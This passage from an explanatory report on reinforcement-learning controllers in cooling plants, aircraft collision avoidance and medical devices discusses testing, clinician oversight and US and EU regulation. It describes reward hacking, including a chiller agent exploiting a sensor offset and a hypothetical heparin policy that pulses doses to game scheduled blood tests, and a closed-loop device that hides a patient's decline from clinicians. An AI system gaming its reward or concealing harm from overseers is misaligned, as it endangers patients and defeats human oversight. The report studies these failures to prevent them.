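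One of the agent's successes has a similar weakness. Sometimes a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor used to check the water temperature. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would show the permitted 45°F, which saved energy and satisfied the constraint. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the agent would have learned the same setting and let the water get too warm while the constraint still appeared satisfied.

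The old controller's records were also poor training data because it had kept many settings constant. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from the weather and the state of the plant, without using the agent's actions. The team discovered this by altering one setting and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected. They then chose the inputs more carefully and trained only on data from the agent's operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

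The team also did not let the networks decide how many chillers to run. Engineers wrote separate rules for this because switching chillers on and off too often was prohibited, and a good decision required looking two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes.

Luo and colleagues describe their method as similar to the one used earlier to cool Google's data centres, where demand is steadier and the agent had fewer decisions to make and fewer constraints. The economics survey doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed RL, because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller used RL and not predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety, since either kind of controller can violate a limit it was never given.

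### How a medical device compares

The three fields differ from medicine, and from one another, in how well engineers can simulate the system, whether they can undo mistakes and how easily they can list the hazards.

| System | Simulator | Undoing a mistake | Listing the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Must predict other road users | Impossible after a serious crash | Crashes are easy to name, but safe behaviour depends on context |
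| ACAS X | Strong on aircraft motion, weaker on pilots | New advice is possible every second until it is too late to manoeuvre | Collision has an exact definition, but bad advice took months to define |
| Cooling plant | None accurate enough at the two sites | The old controller can usually take over | Managers recognised violations but could not list them all |
| Insulin pump | Virtual patients lack much of real life's variation | Food can raise glucose, but nothing removes the insulin | Low glucose is easy to name, but its causes vary from day to day |

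The cooling engineers worked without a simulator because they could experiment on the real plant, where a poor setting might waste energy or make a building uncomfortable until the old controller took over. The ACAS X engineers could not learn from real collisions, but they had the physics of flight and a large collection of radar recordings. Insulin pump designers have neither advantage, because their simulators are less reliable than a model of two aircraft and a dosing error is harder to reverse than a poor chiller setting.

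People also vary more than aircraft do in ways that matter for control. ACAS X can use one table for a whole class of aircraft because the pilots follow the same procedures and the aircraft can all manage the same gentle climb. A safe region for insulin would have to be calculated separately for each patient and adjusted when the patient was ill or exercising.

Medicine could more easily adopt the practice of comparing a new controller with the existing one on many measures, including some that the new one doesn't optimise. Alternating between controllers, as the cooling sites did, can also work for insulin pumps, because glucose responds within hours and the same patient can try both. It can't work for survival after sepsis, because each patient provides only one outcome, whereas a cooling plant produces nearly 300 measurements a day and can go back to its old controller the next morning.

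## Testing, human oversight and regulation

The cooling agent alternated with the old controller on a real plant. Before an insulin pump can be tried this way on a real patient, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough, and no single test can establish that. Zhao proposes an "evidence ladder" of six stages, in which later stages depend on earlier ones but don't replace them.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
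|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Clinicians accept the states, actions, reward and absolute limits | That a policy trained on them is any good |
| Identification | The records contain enough comparable cases to judge the doses | That no unrecorded factor influenced who got which dose |
| Estimation | The policy would probably earn more reward than clinicians did, under stated assumptions | That patients would do better |
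| Stress testing | How far conditions can change before the policy becomes unacceptable | Dangers that nobody thought to simulate |
| Prospective evaluation | Whether the device helps patients on a working ward | Very rare harms, or results in a different hospital |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Whether the benefit lasts | A new fault before it affects anyone |

### A heparin policy on the ladder

Suppose a team trains a heparin-dosing policy on hospital records and rewards it for each blood test in the target range. The policy learns to give the drug in pulses, but the team doesn't know this.

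At the formulation stage, the team writes down who chose the reward, whose outcomes count and which safety rules the policy may never break. A haematologist who reads that the reward counts test results may ask about the hours between tests, while the fault is still very easy to correct. The team should also check what the records mean because, as Zhao points out, a record may show when a doctor ordered a treatment rather than when the patient received it. With heparin, a one-hour error in the recorded time could hide a pulse of the drug.

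To check whether the records can identify a policy's effects, the team counts how often staff gave each dose in each kind of situation. Zhao warns that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state. If staff gave pulses in only one of every 1,000 stretches between tests, the records can't support a policy that gives them every time. The team should also set aside the most recent years, and ideally a whole hospital, for testing. Splitting the records at random mixes old and new practice, which hides how badly a policy performs when practice changes.

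The estimation stage would make this policy look excellent. Off-policy evaluation can overrate an untried policy even when the reward is sound, and here the reward is wrong. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator and comparing the policy with simple clinical rules. But estimators can agree because they share an assumption, as Zhao warns, and here they would all share the faulty reward.

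Stress testing could expose the fault. In a simulator that models clotting hour by hour, the team could move the tests to random hours, and pulsed dosing would lose its advantage. A simulator that predicts only the next scheduled result would not capture the pulses. Zhao also recommends varying the weights in the reward. If a small change produces a very different policy, Zhao says the team has found a problem with its specification rather than the best policy.

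Prospective evaluation begins with silent deployment, in which the policy makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. A pharmacist who read the log of recommendations might notice that the policy suggests a large dose before every test. However, the log can't show what those doses would have done, because the patients received ordinary care.

A controlled trial can show that if it measures the right outcome. Pulsed dosing would appear better in a trial judged by scheduled blood tests. A trial that measured serious bleeding would have to be large. If 2 per cent of patients normally have a serious bleed and the policy doubles that rate, researchers need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Blood tests at unscheduled hours could reveal the fault with far fewer patients.

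Suppose the team finds the pulses, corrects the reward and puts a steadier policy into use. Zhao recommends monitoring the doses it gives, how often staff override it, outcomes for different patient groups and data quality. If the ward changes its testing schedule or starts admitting sicker patients, the team may have to return to an earlier version or repeat the trial. Zhao also wants researchers to publish an "evidence card" showing the highest stage a policy has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation result for a clinical one.

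### Trials in people

Few RL treatment policies have reached a prospective trial. The insulin trials described earlier had only 15 or 16 participants each, and none has yet reported a comparison with a control group. Outside diabetes, Zhao cites a 2014 study by Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas, who used RL to control the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers. Other controllers have been tried only in simulation. For example, *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one tested on virtual patients whose meals were not announced to it.

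Some teams have tested their systems in stages before trying them on patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* started with simulation, then compared its system with hospital physicians and had reviewers judge it blind. The system did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians, with an average dosing error of 1.18 units. The team ran its trial in 16 patients only after these tests.

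*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* also compared its agent with clinicians in several tests. The agent's average dosing error was 0.9 units in internal testing, compared with 1.97 for clinicians, but most of this advantage disappeared in external validation, where the errors were 1.90 and 2.24. In later comparisons, the agent did at least as well as senior clinicians, including on ratings of safety and effectiveness. Dosing error measures the distance from a reference dose, so a small error doesn't show how the agent's doses would affect patients.

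Small trials also provide little information about rare harms. None of the 16 patients with type 2 diabetes had severe low glucose, but even if each patient's true risk were 17 per cent, a group that size would have a 5 per cent chance of having no cases. To rule out a risk of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need to find no cases among about 300 patients.

Researchers can collect evidence much faster when a bad action does little harm. In a micro-randomised trial, software makes repeated decisions at random, such as whether to send a message now, so one person provides many comparisons. The HeartSteps project, which encourages physical activity, helped establish this design. Zhao notes that such trials often measure an immediate change in behaviour rather than a lasting improvement in health. The design would be unethical for a high-risk drug.

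### What a clinician can catch

Developers often respond to doubts about a policy by leaving a clinician in charge. The clinician may accept, change, delay or ignore the advice, so the patient's treatment depends on both the policy and the clinician. Zhao calls this a joint human–AI policy and argues that researchers should test the two together. They should record what the clinician saw, how long the response took and how often the clinician overrode the advice.

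A more accurate system can lead to more bad treatment if its users check it less carefully. Suppose one system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users, who have learned to be suspicious, catch 80 per cent of the errors. Patients then receive bad treatment in 2 per cent of decisions. If a better system is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but its users trust it and catch just 20 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 2.4 per cent.

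These numbers are invented, but Challen and colleagues describe the same tendency, known as automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several other tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. A heparin pump with a long run of good test results, supervised by a busy nurse at the end of a night shift, meets all three conditions. A related tendency, to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for other evidence, is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal.

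Clinicians do not always follow bad advice, however. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw the system's recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. Even if they accepted every optimal recommendation, they must have found an optimal treatment in about 36 per cent of the decisions where the advice was not optimal. This is good evidence that physicians can improve on poor advice when they think carefully about a difficult case. But each physician saw no more than six cases, so the experiment could not show whether they would catch one bad dose after months of good ones.

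A person cannot check every action of a device that acts often. An insulin pump that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day. A patient who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need four hours a day and could never sleep through the night. If one decision in 10,000 were dangerous, the patient would face a dangerous one about every three weeks, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

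One option is for the pump to request help only when its uncertainty is high. Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system acts, holds back, collects more information or calls a person. If the pump referred one decision in 100, the patient would get about five requests a day. This works only if the pump can detect situations it cannot handle reliably, and Challen and colleagues warn that a learned system may still assign high confidence to its output in a situation unlike any in its training data.

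The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) also describes how a closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline from clinicians by changing the treatment to keep a vital sign steady. For example, a pump could hold blood pressure at its target by giving more and more vasopressor, and the low-pressure alarm would stay silent until the drug could no longer keep the pressure up. The FDA recommends that the device display how much drug it has given and warn users when it approaches its safe limits.

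When automatic control stops, the person who takes over may be out of practice. The FDA lists this "skill degradation" among the hazards of automation and advises manufacturers to allow for how long a user needs to respond. For example, if a sensor becomes disconnected, a pump could sound an alarm and continue at a preset rate until somebody arrives.

Clinicians are a useful safeguard for slow decisions, especially when they have information the device lacks. A doctor deciding at the bedside whether to give more fluid may have time to examine the patient and reject bad advice. In a fast control loop, nobody has time to review each dose. People can set limits beforehand and stop the device, but they have to rely on automatic checks for individual doses.

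### Looking for hazards before use

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce those that are too high, and keep updating the analysis with information from production and use. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to define and justify its own criteria.

The FDA recommends this process for closed-loop devices, together with IEC 60601-1-10, a technical standard for such controllers. It divides the causes of hazards into three groups:

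- **Patient:** people respond differently to the same dose, and one person's response changes with illness, other drugs or meals.
- **Device:** a sensor drifts, a message arrives late or a pump delivers the wrong amount.
- **Use:** staff trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to treat without it.

Two of the FDA's recommendations could help manufacturers discover unstated constraints. One is to identify how the device's method differs from current care. If clinicians normally examine the whole patient and the device uses a single measurement, the manufacturer has to consider what the clinicians were noticing. The other is to establish how well the measured quantity represents the one that matters. A ventilator, for instance, may use a fingertip sensor to estimate the oxygen level in arterial blood. For a heparin pump, this would mean comparing six-hourly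 test results with clotting at all hours, because the reward fails when the two differ.

The FDA also suggests limits on the dose, on the total amount given (including any that has yet to take effect) and on how fast the dose may change. Engineers have long limited the rate of change to keep controllers from swinging back and forth. A heparin pump with such a limit might be unable to give pulses, even if its designers never thought of them. Limits from a standard checklist can therefore prevent some reward hacking that nobody has predicted.

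Testing has two parts, which the FDA calls verification and validation. Verification shows that a device meets its specifications, and validation shows that those specifications meet users' needs. A heparin policy that keeps 95 per cent of scheduled tests in range may pass verification, but it fails validation because patients also need stable clotting between tests.

Engineers have extended these methods to learned components. Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers first define the system's role and safety requirements, then gather evidence about the data, the training, the tests of the finished model and its integration into the wider system.

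Festor and colleagues, who applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, say the aim is to trace each hazard of the whole system to a requirement for the learned part. For untreated low blood pressure, the requirement was that the agent should not both withhold vasopressors and give 20 millilitres of fluid an hour or less when average blood pressure was below 55 mmHg. As evidence, they counted how often the agent did this. If the count is too high, engineers change the model and test it again.

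A safety case lets an outsider follow the argument and see where it is weak. A critic could challenge the figure of 55, for example, because doctors have no agreed threshold. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself". A safety case can't include a hazard that nobody has identified, and the engineers who write it usually work for the organisation that wants to use the system.

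### The rules in the United States

The FDA's closed-loop guidance covers insulin pumps, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and devices that adjust blood-pressure drugs. It isn't binding, and manufacturers may meet their legal duties in other ways. If the controller uses machine learning, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. The guidance doesn't list the reward function separately, but a full description of RL training would have to include it.

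The FDA says the guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plan with it before applying. In January 2025 it published broader draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices from design to use. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to issue a final version, which is on the "B-list" of planned guidance in an FDA agenda.

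### The rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act adds requirements to existing medical-device law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that device law requires an outside body to assess. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the high-risk rules.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, ensure adequate accuracy and monitor the system after sale. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias as a risk those people should be able to watch for.

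These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

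Manufacturers may also face fewer duties than the AI Act now lists. Where device law already gives equal protection, the European Commission can limit the matching duty under the Act, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to its own sector's law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry association sought a similar arrangement for medical devices but did not get it. However, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would leave the AI Act only a limited role for these devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

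### Devices that keep learning

An agent that keeps learning after approval gradually moves away from the policy that regulators assessed. It may also learn from data that its own decisions have influenced. If nurses often override a pump, for example, their corrections enter its training data, and if they follow it, the doses it chose do. Challen and colleagues also warn that when doctors suddenly stop using a drug for safety reasons, a system that learns from past cases has no data on the new practice.

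In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission to change an approved device. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, it can instead ask for approval in advance of a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes within the plan then need no further application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

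The plan can cover updates that the software makes by itself, as The National Law Review explains. However, in late 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, Healthcare Dive reported.

The AI Act takes a similar approach. A system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment if its changes stay within those the provider specified at the first one. Assessment bodies use a list of codes to state which systems they are qualified to assess, and the 2026 amendment gives "AI systems that learn from their environment" their own code.

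How well such plans protect patients depends on what the manufacturer measures at each update. Suppose a heparin pump retrains every month, and the new version replaces the old one if it keeps at least as many scheduled blood tests in range. Every update could pass while the policy moved closer to pulsed dosing. A safer plan would include blood tests at hours the pump couldn't predict and require a new trial if the pump's doses moved too far from those in the original trial.
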